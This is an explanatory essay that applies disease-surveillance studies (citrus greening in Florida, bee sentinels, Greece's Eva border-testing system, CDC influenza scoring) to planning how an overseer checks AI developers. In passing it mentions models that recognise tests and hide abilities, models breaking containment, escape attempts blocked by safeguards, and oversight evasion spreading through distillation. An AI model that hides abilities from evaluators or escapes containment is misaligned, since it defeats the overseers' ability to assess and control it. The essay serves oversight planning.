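### Where to inspect Florida's citrus trees

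Citrus greening is a bacterial disease spread by a small insect. Inspectors first found it in Florida in 2005, and it decimated the state's citrus industry within a decade. In *Optimising risk-based surveillance for early detection of invasive plant pathogens*, Mastin, Gottwald and colleagues (2020) asked where inspectors should have been looking before 2005.

They divided Florida into squares one kilometre wide and simulated 1,000 epidemics, in which the disease arrives from abroad and spreads from square to square. In the basic design, inspectors visit 20 squares once a year and check 50 trees in each, with a 50% chance of detecting the disease in an infected tree. The inspectors succeed if they find at least one case before 1% of the state's citrus is infected.

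If a share φ of the trees in a square have reached a detectable stage, the chance that inspectors miss the disease on one visit is

(1 − 0.5 × φ)^50

This is about 60% when φ is 2%, but 8% when φ is 10%. Checking many trees therefore makes up for a mediocre test only when the disease is fairly common in the square.

A program chose the 20 squares by starting with one set and repeatedly swapping squares in and out to search for the set with the highest average chance of success across the simulated epidemics. The best set formed eight clusters, mostly in commercial citrus areas in the centre of the state, and had a 97% chance of success. Florida's real inspections before 2005 had focused on three areas, none of which were in this set.

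Conventional targeting gives each square a risk score and selects squares with a probability proportional to that score. The conventional methods needed between 2 and 13 times as many sites to match the optimised plan's chance of detection. Mastin and colleagues put the cost of one site at $620 a year, with $120 for a surveyor's day and $500 to test 50 trees in a laboratory at $10 each. The average costs in the table cover detection targets from 50% to 95%.

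| How inspectors choose sites | Average yearly cost | Yearly cost for a 95% chance of detection | Sites needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised as a set | $3,594 | $8,859 | 14 |
| Best conventional risk score | $7,534 | $19,282 | 31 |
| At random | $42,092 | $88,689 | 143 |

The best risk score multiplied the chance of the disease arriving in a square by the amount of citrus there. It cost a little over twice as much as the optimised plan at both ends of the range, so the factor of 13 applies only to random placement. Most of the saving came from using any sensible measure of risk, and accounting for the links between sites then halved the remaining cost. An AI overseer who doesn't know how developers affect one another would still gain a lot from roughly ranking them by risk.

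The comparison probably overstates the optimised plan's advantage, because Mastin and colleagues tested it on new epidemics from the same simulator, so its assumptions about how the disease spreads were accurate. They also tested wrong assumptions about how often the disease arrives, and the plan still did better than the alternatives unless the true rate was at least 3,200 times the assumed one. That is encouraging for AI, where the probability of a dangerous capability is mostly a guess. But they left errors about how the disease spreads within the state to later work, and errors about these links seem more likely to undermine a plan that relies on them.

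### Correlated risk in three sites

Mastin and colleagues use a small example to show why choosing the riskiest sites can fail. Sites A and B are neighbours, and site C is far away. In two of three equally likely scenarios, the disease is in both A and B, and in the third it is only in C. Inspectors can visit two sites.

A and B are infected in the same two scenarios out of three, and C only in the third, so inspectors who ranked the sites by risk would visit A and B. If s is the sensitivity of the test, their chance of finding the disease is (2/3) × (1 − (1 − s)²). If they visit A and C instead, exactly one of their sites is infected in every scenario, so their chance is s.

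| Sensitivity | Inspect A and B | Inspect A and C |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 80% |
| 100% | 67% | 100% |

Visiting B is redundant if the test is perfect, because testing at A has already shown whether the disease is present. A weak test may miss the disease at A, so visiting B gives a second chance to detect it where it is more likely to be.

The crossover depends on how the risk divides between the two areas. If the disease is in A and B with probability q, and otherwise in C, covering both areas is better when s is greater than 2 − 1/q. This threshold is 50% in this example, where q is two thirds. If q is 90%, the test must detect 89% of cases for the visit to C to be worthwhile.

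The Florida simulations followed the same pattern. With a perfect test, the best sites were spread across the citrus areas. With a test of 1% sensitivity, they clustered in a few places that had a lot of citrus and where the disease was likely to arrive. Optimisation also improved less on conventional targeting when the test was weak.

The argument for a second attempt assumes that the two tests fail independently, which is reasonable for different trees but may not be for AI models. A model that can recognise a test and hide an ability might do so every time. If both tests miss for the same reason, visiting A and B finds the disease with probability (2/3) × s, which is always worse than visiting A and C. An overseer that wants to test the same developer again would therefore do better to use a different kind of test.

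The opposite mistake is to treat linked sites as independent when calculating the chance of detection. Weis, Hébert-Dufresne and Young (2025), in *Message passing for epidemiological interventions on networks with loops*, warn that this can cluster sentinel sites in one part of a network. Suppose an outbreak has a 60% chance of reaching each of two neighbouring sites within a month, and a 40% chance of reaching a distant one. If the neighbours were independent, the outbreak would have an 84% chance of reaching at least one of them (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). But if an outbreak that reaches one always reaches the other, the chance is only 60%. Sampling one neighbour and the distant site would raise it to 76%, provided those two are independent.

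### Reconciling the two studies

With a better test, the best plan in the wastewater study uses a single site, while the best plan in the citrus study spreads sampling more widely. This is partly because the studies vary different errors. The citrus study, by Mastin and colleagues, varies how many cases the inspectors miss and leaves out false alarms. Inspecting the same place again can catch a missed case, so frequent misses are a reason to concentrate inspections on fewer sites. In the wastewater study, false alarms are the decisive error. Each extra sampling day adds another chance of a false alarm, so frequent false alarms are a reason to sample each site less often and, in that study's example, to use both sites.

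The studies also differ in how far apart the places are. In the cases where Impalli and colleagues recommend a single site, an outbreak in either town soon shows up in the other. In Florida the disease could pass the 1% limit before it reached every cluster, so inspectors in one cluster might learn of an outbreak in another too late.

The pieces of advice are compatible if the overseer groups places that are closely linked. Each separate cluster of risk needs its own watcher, which the linked places within it can share. If the tests miss a lot and there aren't enough staff to inspect every cluster properly, it is better to leave out the least risky cluster than to inspect all of them badly.

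### Sentinels in convenient places

Few real surveillance networks were designed using this kind of calculation. England and Wales have 131 sentinel apiaries, where inspectors regularly check honeybees for foreign pests and diseases. Keeling, Datta and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient use of sentinel sites*, simulated invasions among more than 50,000 apiaries, starting near likely points of entry such as ports and bee importers. The existing sentinels did no better than the same number placed at random. They were spread fairly evenly over the country, which gave regional inspectors similar workloads but didn't account for where pests were likely to arrive.

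Moving the 131 sentinels closer to the likely points of entry made them as effective as about 500 randomly placed ones. This gain comes partly from the simulation's design, since the invasions started at those points. Keeling and colleagues acknowledge that the gain depends on knowing where pests are likely to invade.

They also found a rough rule for placing sentinels that needs much less computation. When each apiary is assigned to its nearest sentinel, the sentinels in a good network each cover about the same expected amount of infection. An AI overseer could use the same rule to assign staff, giving each person an equal share of the estimated risk rather than an equal number of companies. For a fixed number of inspections, visiting each sentinel three to five times a season worked better than visiting many sentinels rarely or a few very often.

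Sentinels were more useful when an outbreak grew quickly. When it doubled every week, using just one apiary in a thousand as a sentinel substantially reduced the outbreak's size at detection. When it doubled only once a year, a few sentinels made little difference, because beekeepers had time to notice the disease themselves. Keeling and colleagues suggest that teaching beekeepers what to look for might generally be a better use of money. The value of sentinels in fast outbreaks is a further reason for AI overseers not to rely on incident reports where a capability jump is likely.

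Convenience influences other networks too. *The DIOS framework for optimizing infectious disease surveillance* (Cheng, Collender and colleagues, 2020) notes that the World Health Organization recommends choosing influenza sites partly by whether a clinic is willing and can cover the cost. The criteria don't include how much a site would improve the network. Overseers that depend on developers' goodwill choose what to monitor in much the same way.

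Convenient locations sometimes work anyway, as a network in Puerto Rico shows. A few hospitals and clinics there serve as sentinel sites, offering tests to patients with fever, while a separate system collects reports from the whole island. Hernandez-Romieu, Madewell and colleagues (2026), in *Utility of sentinel surveillance as an early warning system for emerging pathogens*, found that trends at the sentinel sites ran up to eight weeks ahead of island-wide reports for Zika and up to three weeks ahead for epidemic dengue. The sites gave no lead for chikungunya, which is also carried by mosquitoes.

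Hernandez-Romieu and colleagues attribute this partly to geography. During the chikungunya outbreak, 85% of the sentinel cases came from the Ponce region, while transmission was more intense around San Juan and in the north-east. But 98% of the sentinel Zika cases also came from Ponce, and the network gave its longest warning for Zika. Shortages of laboratory tests also delayed both systems during the chikungunya outbreak, so location can't be the whole explanation. Still, a network concentrated in one region gives early warning only of outbreaks that reach that region early.

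### Tracking a trend takes fewer sites than early warning

The right number of sites also depends on what the authority wants to know. Fairchild, Polgreen and colleagues (2013), in *How many suffice?*, used two million insurance records to test alternatives to Iowa's 19 influenza sentinel sites. A network with 59% fewer sites could identify when the flu season started, peaked and ended as well as the existing one, but the state could drop only two sites and still detect as large a share of all cases.

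Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Effective Sampling Strategies for Wastewater Surveillance*, reached a similar result with real measurements of the virus that causes COVID-19. In Hong Kong, the best 6 of 12 sites reproduced the citywide trend almost perfectly, and 920 of the 924 possible sets of six tracked it reasonably well, so the choice of sites hardly mattered for tracking the trend. Zheng and colleagues caution that the best choice may be different for early warning.

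By then the virus had spread throughout the city, so levels at the sampling sites rose and fell together. An overseer that wants to know how fast AI is improving in general could likewise test only a few leading developers. Finding the first developer with a particular dangerous capability is harder, since that developer may be one of those left out.

Even early warning has diminishing returns. *Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks* simulated testing wastewater from aircraft and found that 10 to 20 well-chosen sites could serve the whole world, with little gain from adding many more. That works because air travel links most countries closely. Monitoring a similarly short list of AI developers would be enough only if the developers were as closely linked.

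### When one AI developer is informative about another

AI developers do not infect each other, so something else has to make a finding at one informative about another. Several kinds of link could do so:

- Staff who move between companies may take the same training methods and the same blind spots with them.
- Developers that use the same code or build on the same base model may inherit the same flaws.
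- Companies that get similar chips at the same time may become more capable at about the same time.
- A common investor may push several companies towards the same goals, though this link is probably the weakest.

There is some evidence that models from different companies resemble one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of tests and 60% in another, about double the baseline or more. More accurate models agreed more, which suggests that the leading developers may be more informative about one another than the rest are.

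*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The study suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible reasons. Both results concern mistakes in answering questions, so they don't establish that the same companies would acquire a dangerous capability together, or that their security would fail in the same way.

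Distillation could create a more direct link. In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's output picks up one of its traits, such as a preference, even though the output has no apparent connection to that trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reported that this happens mainly when both models start from the same initial version. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that it can also happen between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. If this applies to commercial models, testing the original model would give some information about models that other companies distilled from it. The experiments tracked preferences, so it is still unclear whether a tendency to evade oversight would pass on as easily.

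How close the link has to be depends on the decision. Suppose developers A and B each have a 10% chance of being dangerous, as in the first section's example, and the overseer has the same imperfect test for B. The overseer first finds out for certain whether A is dangerous. If the correlation between A being dangerous and B being dangerous is ρ, B's chance of being dangerous becomes 0.10 × (1 − ρ) when A is safe and 0.10 + 0.90 × ρ when A is dangerous.

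| Correlation between A and B | B's chance of danger if A is safe | Value of then testing B | B's chance of danger if A is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4.6 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 2.6 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.3 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 2% | 0 | 82% |

If the test costs 1 unit, a safe result at A justifies skipping B only when the correlation is above about 0.55. An imperfect test of A would raise that threshold. A dangerous result at A is useful at much lower correlations. At 0.3, it raises the probability that B is dangerous to 37%, well above the 20% at which intervention becomes worthwhile. If the correlation is moderate, B is therefore worth checking even after a safe result at A, and worth checking quickly after a dangerous one.

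No one seems to have measured this correlation for dangerous capabilities or containment failures, and the forecasting figures can't substitute for it. Whenever an overseer finds a serious problem at one developer, it could test a closely linked developer and an unconnected one for the same problem. Recording the results would let it start to estimate the correlation.

The correlation probably also differs by type of problem. Open-weight models have matched the leaders' hacking ability within months, so testing the leaders gives useful warning of what many other developers will soon have. Other developers' safeguards don't follow the leaders' in the same way, as DeepSeek's poor results against jailbreaks showed. An overseer might therefore use a few leading developers as sentinels for capability, but would have to check each developer's safeguards and containment separately.

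## Border testing in Greece: moving tests as results arrive

Sentinel sites usually stay where an authority puts them, regardless of their results. In the summer of 2020, Greece instead moved its COVID-19 tests between groups of travellers every day as results arrived. It had reopened to tourists but could test only about a sixth of arriving households. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes Eva, the system that chose whom to test at all 40 of the country's entry points from 6 August to 1 November.

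### From a traveller's form to an estimate

Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving the household's country and region of origin and the age group and gender of the person who completed the form. About 17,000 regions, ten age groups and three gender options made more than 500,000 combinations, far too many to estimate separately.

Eva therefore began by treating all travellers from a country as one type. Once a week it ran a LASSO regression, a statistical method that keeps only the factors that clearly improve a prediction, to find regions whose travellers tested positive more often than others from the same country. It could then treat travellers from Madrid, for example, separately from those from the rest of Spain. Age and gender never improved the predictions, probably because one person filled in the form for the whole household.

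Eva then estimated each type's prevalence, the share of its travellers who were infected. It used only the latest 14 days of results because infection rates changed quickly. Only about 2 in 1,000 travellers tested positive, so the raw share of positives was unreliable for countries with few visitors. For those countries, its typical error was at least 1.8 percentage points, nine times the typical prevalence, so assuming that nobody was infected would have been more accurate.

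To reduce this error, Eva combined each type's own results with the average for countries under the same travel restrictions:

estimate = (S × m + n × r) / (S + n)

Here m is the average prevalence, r is the raw share of positives among the type's n tests, and S is the weight given to the average, measured in tests. Suppose S is 300 and m is 0.2%. A country with one positive in 50 tests has a raw share of 2% but an estimate of about 0.46%. A country with 100 positives in 5,000 tests has the same raw share but an estimate of 1.9%.

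### Why Greece tested people who were probably healthy

Mathematicians call the next step a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler can exploit, by playing the machine with the best record so far, or explore, by trying another to learn about it. If Greece had tested only the types with the highest estimates, it would soon have had no recent results for the others and could have missed a sudden rise in one of them.

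Eva ranked types by a number called an optimistic Gittins index, which rises with both the estimated prevalence and the uncertainty about it. If p is a type's true prevalence and γ is the weight on future results, the index λ solves

λ = (1 − γ) × E[p] + γ × E[max(p, λ)]

where E is the average over the possible values of p. The formula compares a guaranteed success rate of λ with testing one traveller, learning p and then keeping whichever rate is higher. It is optimistic because one test cannot reveal p.

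Suppose Greece knows that 0.4% of travellers from one country are infected, so that country's index is 0.4%. In a second country, prevalence has a 90% chance of being 0.1% and a 10% chance of being 2.1%, which averages 0.3%. If γ is 0.9, the second country's index is about 1.15%, so Greece tests its travellers first despite the lower average.

Delayed results made this harder, because laboratories took up to 48 hours and Eva had to assign each day's tests in advance. In a companion paper, *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani and colleagues explain that a standard algorithm would keep sending tests to the same uncertain type until results arrived, which might use thousands of tests. Eva instead updated its figures as soon as it assigned a test, as if the expected result had already come back. For a type with an estimated prevalence of 0.2%, each assigned test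 counted as 0.002 of a positive and 0.998 of a negative. The estimate stayed the same but the uncertainty shrank, so the type's index fell and later tests could go to other types.

Each entry point also had a limit on tests. When a type ranked highest, Eva tested a traveller of that type at the entry point with the most tests left. This saved tests at busier entry points for rare types, such as travellers from North Macedonia, who arrived at only a few entry points.

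To guard against sudden changes, Eva gave past evidence only 10% to 50% of its normal weight each day. Bastani and colleagues adjusted this percentage so that every type with enough travellers received at least 500 tests a fortnight.

For most of the season, about 40% of tests went to travellers whom a policy without exploration would not have tested. Exploration lowered the average estimated prevalence among the people tested by only about 20%, because many of the extra tests went to types with a moderate risk. Some officials still thought these tests were wasteful, until graphs of the uncertainty showed them that a type with a low estimate could still have a high risk.

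### How many more infections Eva found

The table shows how many infections Eva found for each infection another policy would have found with the same number of tests. The last three policies test travellers in proportion to figures their home countries publish.

| Alternative policy | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| Cases per person | 1.45 | 1.09 |
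| Deaths per person | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Share of tests positive | 1.25 | 1.14 |

The advantage shrank in October, when fewer tourists came and Greece could test 31% of them, up from 18%. Targeting is most useful when tests are scarce, and it makes no difference if everyone is tested. The October gains over using published figures are also small compared with their margins of error, so they could be due to chance.

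Bastani and colleagues argue that published figures poorly predicted infections among travellers. They trained models on these figures to identify countries with a prevalence above 0.5%. Four models scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A fifth, which was also given the country each figure came from, scored 0.62. Published cases typically lagged infections among travellers by nine days, and German visitors, at least, were younger than Germany's population.

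But the models had to predict Eva's estimates, which were uncertain, so some of their failure may reflect noise in those estimates. The published figures also had some value. By the study's numbers, policies that followed them would have found roughly 28% to 47% more infections than random testing in the peak season. An AI overseer with no test results of its own could therefore gain something from public benchmarks, though DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks for V4 shows how flattering they can be.

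Greece also used Eva's estimates to decide when to require a negative test before travel. Compared with acting nine days later, this kept out additional infected travellers, equal in number to 6.7% of those Eva caught. Nature Asia's summary leaves out that baseline, so a reader could mistake the figure for a share of all infected travellers.

### Estimating what other policies would have found

Greece did not run the alternative policies, so Bastani and colleagues estimated their results using inverse propensity weighting. This method scales the infections found in each group by how much more or less often another policy would have tested that group. If Eva tested 40% of one country's travellers and found eight infections, a policy that tested 20% would have found about four. If Eva tested 5% of another country's travellers and found one infection, testing 20% would also have found about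 four.

This works even if Eva's prevalence estimates are wrong, because Eva picked travellers at random within each type and entry point. It requires testing some travellers of every type, so exploration also made the evaluation possible. The second country shows a weakness of the method, since an estimate of four infections depends on a single positive test. Bastani and colleagues left out the most extreme weights, but the comparison with random testing is still fairly uncertain, with a range of about 1.6 to 2.2 at one standard deviation either way.

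The calculation keeps the arriving travellers and entry restrictions the same under every policy. It counts infections found at the border, so it doesn't measure how many illnesses Eva prevented inside Greece.

A more important gap for AI oversight is that none of the alternatives to Eva learned from border tests. Some of Eva's advantage may have come from having recent results on the relevant travelers, and some from deliberate exploration. A policy that used the same results but always tested the riskiest types might have done nearly as well, or might have missed a surge. The comparison can't separate these effects, so it doesn't establish that 40% was a good share to devote to exploration.

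### Subjects that change while nobody is looking

In the classic bandit problem, a slot machine stays the same until somebody plays it. Infection rates abroad changed whether or not Greece was testing, and AI developers also change between checks. *On an index policy for restless bandits* (Weber and Weiss, 1990) uses "restless" for projects whose state changes even when nobody works on them.

In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a way to rank such projects. A project's Whittle index is the penalty for making a check at which the decision-maker would be indifferent between checking the project now and leaving it alone. Someone with time for three checks chooses the three projects with the highest indices. The main advantage is that each index can be calculated separately. Twenty actors with ten possible states each have 10^20 joint states between them, but only 200 indices, one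 for each actor in each state.

The ranking isn't always optimal. *When are Kalman-Filter Restless Bandits Indexable?* (2015) notes that it approaches optimality as the number of projects grows, if certain conditions hold. In *A Whittle Index Approach to Minimizing Functions of Age of Information* (2019), Tripathi and Modiano proved that it is exactly optimal for two information sources with reliable connections.

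Their work concerns wireless networks, where the age of information is the time since the last update. Suppose the monthly cost of outdated information about an AI actor is w times its age in months, and a check costs C. Checking every H months then costs, on average,

w × (H + 1) / 2 + C / H

a month. Intervals of H and H + 1 months cost the same when C = w × H × (H + 1) / 2. The index of an actor last checked h months ago is therefore

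index = w × h × (h + 1) / 2

An actor with a w of 10 has an index of 10 after one month, while an actor with a w of 1 needs four months to reach 10. The first actor is ten times as important but gets only about four times as many checks, because the index grows roughly with the square of the waiting time.

This formula assumes that the cost of not looking keeps rising. Often it levels off. In *Uncertainty-of-Information Scheduling* (2021), each subject switches between two states, and the observer's belief drifts towards a fixed level when no new observations arrive. If a safe actor becomes dangerous with probability a each month, and a dangerous one becomes safe with probability b, the chance of danger k months after a check found the actor safe is

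a / (a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)^k)

The table compares a slow actor (a = 2%, b = 8%) with a fast one (a = 5%, b = 20%). The value of a test is based on the losses and error rates from the first section's example.

| Months since the last check | Slow actor: chance of danger | Value of a test | Fast actor: chance of danger | Value of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 | 5% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 5.4% | 1.6 | 11.6% | 5.6 |
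| 6 | 9.4% | 4.2 | 16.4% | 8.9 |
| 12 | 14.4% | 7.5 | 19.4% | 10.8 |

If a test costs 1 unit, the fast actor is worth testing again after one month and the slow one after three. The chance of danger levels off at 20% for both, but a clean result goes out of date sooner for the fast actor. These values count only the benefit to the next decision, while a full Whittle index would also count the benefit to later ones. The overseer also has to know a and b, and for AI developers it could at best roughly estimate them from how often those developers have surprised people before.

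### When exploring beats going to the likeliest places

Once Eva had estimated the prevalence for each type of traveller, it treated the types as separate. In a network, testing one place can also improve the estimates for neighbouring places. *Toward optimal disease surveillance with graph-based active learning* (Tsui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies how to choose places to test in order to map where a disease is. It uses active learning, which means choosing each new observation by how much it should improve a model's predictions.

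They simulated outbreaks that had reached 10%, 30% or 50% of the places in a network. A model used the places already tested to predict which others were infected, and each policy then chose the next place. The main contenders were:

- testing the place whose own status was most uncertain, which tends to follow the boundary between infected and uninfected areas
- testing where the surrounding places were most uncertain, which favours unexplored areas
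- testing the best-connected places
- testing the neighbours of places known to be infected, much as contact tracers do

On a simple grid, exploring unknown areas gave the best predictions for roughly the first 30 tests. The two uncertainty-based policies were about equal up to 50 tests, and following the boundary was better after that. The pattern was similar on a network of travel between Italian provinces. With few tests, getting a rough picture of the whole network was more useful than tracing one boundary precisely.

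Exploration did worse on the global air travel network, where a few hubs connect many countries. Testing the best-connected places worked better there, especially early in an outbreak. Tsui and colleagues explain this with results from an artificial network with a similar structure, where often one neighbour was infected and another was not. The model predicted poorly on that network, so its uncertainty was a poor guide to where to test. Later in an outbreak, the hubs were already infected, and continuing to test them left the outer parts of the network unexplored.

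Testing the neighbours of known infections was generally a poor way to map the disease. It could work early on with very few tests, while the infections were still close together. The study scored policies on their predictions for untested places, so this policy might do better for an authority that mainly wants to find infected people, as Greece did.

The simulations assume that tests make no errors and that the pattern of disease does not change during testing, and neither assumption holds for AI. Still, nobody has measured the links between AI developers, so an overseer's situation is closer to the air travel case than to the grid. The overseer would probably do better to start with developers whose models many others build on than to trust a detailed model of which developers resemble each other.

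### Learning from a few results a year

On one typical day, Eva's estimates were based on 64,161 tests from the previous two weeks, or about 130 infections at 2 positives per 1,000 tests. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, had only a handful of known escapes to learn from in 2026.

Bastani and colleagues chose a minimum of 500 tests because that was roughly enough to tell a prevalence of 0.5% from one of 0.1%, though the results can still mislead. At a prevalence of 0.5%, there is an 8% chance that all 500 tests come back negative, and at 0.1% there is a 39% chance of at least one positive.

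Suppose an AI overseer wants to know whether a developer's models break containment in 5% of tests or in 1%. These rates are ten times those in the border example, so about 50 tests would give a roughly similar level of precision. At one test a month, that would take more than four years, while the leading AI model typically changes every seven weeks. Even if the models passed every monthly test for a year, their failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

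Eva's method of combining results with an average hardly adapts when there are so few results. If the overseer's initial judgement counts as much as 20 tests, two new results make up only 9% of the updated estimate, and the allocation barely changes. If the initial judgement counts for much less, the overseer will move staff in response to single results that may be due to luck. No choice of weights solves this, because so few results don't provide enough information.

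However, the comparison with border testing is too pessimistic about measuring capabilities. A COVID-19 test gives one result for one traveller, while an evaluation of an AI model can include hundreds of tasks and measure its hacking ability fairly well in a week. So an overseer can reasonably move effort towards a developer after one surprising capability result. It has much less reason to move effort away after one clean containment test, because a single test is likely to miss rare failures.

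An overseer could also learn faster from events that are more common than escapes, such as escape attempts that a developer's safeguards blocked. If there are 20 blocked attempts for every escape, counting blocked attempts gives a similarly precise estimate about 20 times sooner. But this works only if the ratio is similar at every developer. A company with good monitoring will record more blocked attempts than a careless one, so it could look more dangerous.

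Some of Eva's design doesn't depend on having many results. While an overseer waits for one team's evaluation of a developer, it can count most of the expected information as already on its way and send its next team elsewhere. It can also separate the resources it can move quickly from those it has to arrange in advance. Greece reassigned tests every day, but it fixed its network of 32 laboratories for the summer because officials thought changing it midway would be too expensive and risky, according to Bastani and colleagues. Specialist staff and access agreements with developers are probably also slow to change, so an overseer would need to arrange some access to less important developers before it had a reason to use it.

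The 40% share for exploration is harder to apply to AI oversight. Greece could use what it learned about a country on Monday to choose better among thousands of travellers later that week, but an AI overseer may get to use a finding only once or twice before the developer releases another model. A maximum time between checks is easier to justify than a fixed share of the budget, and the overseer can shorten it for developers that change quickly. DeepSeek's rise suggests a limit of about a month for such developers, even if the previous check found nothing unusual.

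## Influenza viruses: scoring threats before they matter

Greece had tens of thousands of recent test results to guide its choices. People who prepare for influenza pandemics have much less data, because they must decide which animal viruses to study before any of them spreads between people. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) therefore asks experts to score each virus, much as an AI overseer might rate developers by their future importance. Two outbreaks that surprised health authorities, in 2009 and 2024, give some idea of how far to trust such judgements.

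### How experts score a virus

CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* scores influenza viruses that circulate in animals but not in people. Each virus gets an emergence score for the risk that it will become able to spread easily from person to person, and an impact score for how much harm it would do if that happened.

Both scores use the same ten criteria with different weights. Experts ranked the criteria by importance for each question, and a formula turned the ranks into weights. The criterion ranked k-th out of K gets

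weight = (1/K) × (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/K)

With ten criteria, the top-ranked one gets 29.3% of the total weight and the lowest-ranked gets 1%. *Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk* (Trock, Burke and Cox, 2015) explains that ranking the criteria was easier for the experts than choosing exact weights, and reduced each expert's bias towards their own field. The experts mostly agreed, with 27 of 29 calling evidence of human infections the most important criterion for emergence.

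Specialists from several US agencies rate a virus from 1 (low risk) to 10 (high risk) on each criterion they know about. CDC averages the ratings for each criterion, multiplies each average by that criterion's weight and adds up the results. A total below 4 counts as low risk and a total of 8 or more as high. The table gives the ratings from CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT)* (2024) for an H5N1 bird flu virus from a Texas dairy worker.

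| Criterion | Weight for emergence | Weight for impact | Rating of the Texas virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human infections so far | 29.3% | 14.3% | 4.75 |
| Transmission between laboratory animals | 19.3% | 3.4% | 7.00 |
| Ability to bind to human cells | 14.3% | 6.5% | 3.00 |
| Lack of immunity in the population | 11.0% | 19.3% | 9.14 |
| Range of animals infected | 8.5% | 1.0% | 7.00 |
| Genetic warning signs | 6.5% | 4.8% | 6.50 |
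| Mismatch with existing vaccines | 4.8% | 8.5% | 4.71 |
| Global spread in animals | 3.4% | 2.1% | 6.17 |
| Severity of disease | 2.1% | 29.3% | 6.71 |
| Resistance to antiviral drugs | 1.0% | 11.0% | 3.40 |
| **Total** | | | **5.79 for emergence, 6.12 for impact** |

Separate scores are useful because the two risks can differ. In Trock and colleagues' examples, a pig virus that infected some Americans in 2011 scored 6.6 for emergence and 5.4 for impact, while an H5N1 virus from Vietnam scored 5.2 for emergence and 6.6 for impact. A single combined score would have made them look almost the same, although the first seemed more likely to spread and the second more likely to kill.

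The scores are not probabilities. An emergence score of 5.79 does not mean a 58% chance of a pandemic, and CDC states that the tool cannot predict the next one. An overseer could use similar scores to rank AI developers, but could not put the scores directly into the value-of-information formulas.

Adding up the criteria also lets a high rating on one make up for a low rating on another. If the Texas virus became able to bind perfectly to human cells, and nothing else changed, its emergence score would rise only from 5.79 to 6.79. Yet this ability may be close to a requirement for a pandemic. Adding up criteria for AI developers would cause the same problem if a developer had plenty of chips but nobody able to use them.

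### What new evidence did to the scores

In April 2013, CDC's experts scored H7N9, a bird flu virus that had just begun to infect people in China. Nobody yet knew whether it could spread between laboratory animals, and the experts first rated it 1 on that criterion, the lowest rating. Its emergence score was 5.2. A month later, after early laboratory results, they raised the rating to 7, and the emergence score rose to 6.2. The change in that one rating added 1.16 points, more than the net increase in the score.

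The first score was in effect calculated as if missing evidence meant low risk. An AI overseer would make the same mistake if it gave a developer a low score because nobody had tested its models. It would be more accurate to report the range of scores that the missing rating could produce. Moving that rating from 1 to 10 changes the emergence score by 1.7 points but the impact score by only 0.3, so the range also shows that the experiment would reduce uncertainty mainly about emergence.

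A virus's score can fall even as cases rise. The pig virus infected 12 people in 2011 and 309 in 2012, but its emergence score fell to 6.1 and its impact score to 4.5. Blood tests had found that many adults already had antibodies against it. An overseer that only counted incidents would have raised the scores.

The H5N1 scores have changed little since 2023. The first row below is worked out from the changes CDC reported in 2024, and the last two rows come from CDC's *Results of Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* (2025).

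| Source of the H5N1 virus | Year scored | Emergence | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish mink farm | 2023 | 5.13 | 6.24 |
| Texas, dairy worker | 2024 | 5.79 | 6.12 |
| California, type found in cattle | 2025 | 5.59 | 5.91 |
| Washington state, type found in wild birds and poultry | 2025 | 5.21 | 6.00 |

All four are in the moderate band. The ranges that experts considered acceptable for the two newest viruses overlap with those for the earlier ones, according to CIDRAP's *CDC review of two more US H5N1 viruses similar to earlier assessments*, so the small differences mean little. *Trait-based ViTAP assessment of pandemic potential for US avian influenza A (H5N1)* (Jones and Beitelshees, 2026) used a separate scoring system and reached a similar result, giving the virus 3.28 out of 5, or moderate to high risk. Traits related to transmission added the most uncertainty to that score.

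CDC rates a virus's current danger separately from its future danger. *Risk to People in the United States from Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (CDC, 2025) rated the current risk as low for the general public and moderate to high for people in contact with infected animals. An overseer could likewise rate a developer's current and future importance separately.

### The 2009 pandemic came from an unwatched place

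The 2009 H1N1 pandemic happened before CDC developed its tool, but it still tests whether experts knew where to look. Governments were mainly preparing for H5N1 from Asia, according to *New York State Emergency Preparedness and Response to Influenza Pandemics 1918–2018*, but the new virus came from pigs in Mexico.

It took years to trace the 2009 H1N1 pandemic to pigs in Mexico. Mena, Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Origins of the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic in swine in Mexico*, sequenced 58 viruses collected from Mexican pigs between 2010 and 2014. Eighteen of them, all from the centre-west of the country, combined the same three families of pig virus as the pandemic strain. One of these families was European and had probably arrived with live pigs imported for breeding. Scientists had never before found it in pigs in the Americas. When the pandemic began, nobody had published a complete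 genome of any influenza virus from Mexico's pigs, so experts could not have assessed the threat from these viruses even if they had had a scoring system.

Tests on sick people revealed the virus. *Department of Defense influenza and other respiratory disease surveillance* describes how two US Navy research projects each sampled a child in southern California. One project was trying out a new diagnostic device, and the other was monitoring infections near the Mexican border. Both children had influenza A of no known human subtype. Most American clinical laboratories would have missed this because their tests could not distinguish subtypes, as *Introduction of a Novel Swine-Origin Influenza A (H1N1) Virus into Milwaukee, Wisconsin* notes.

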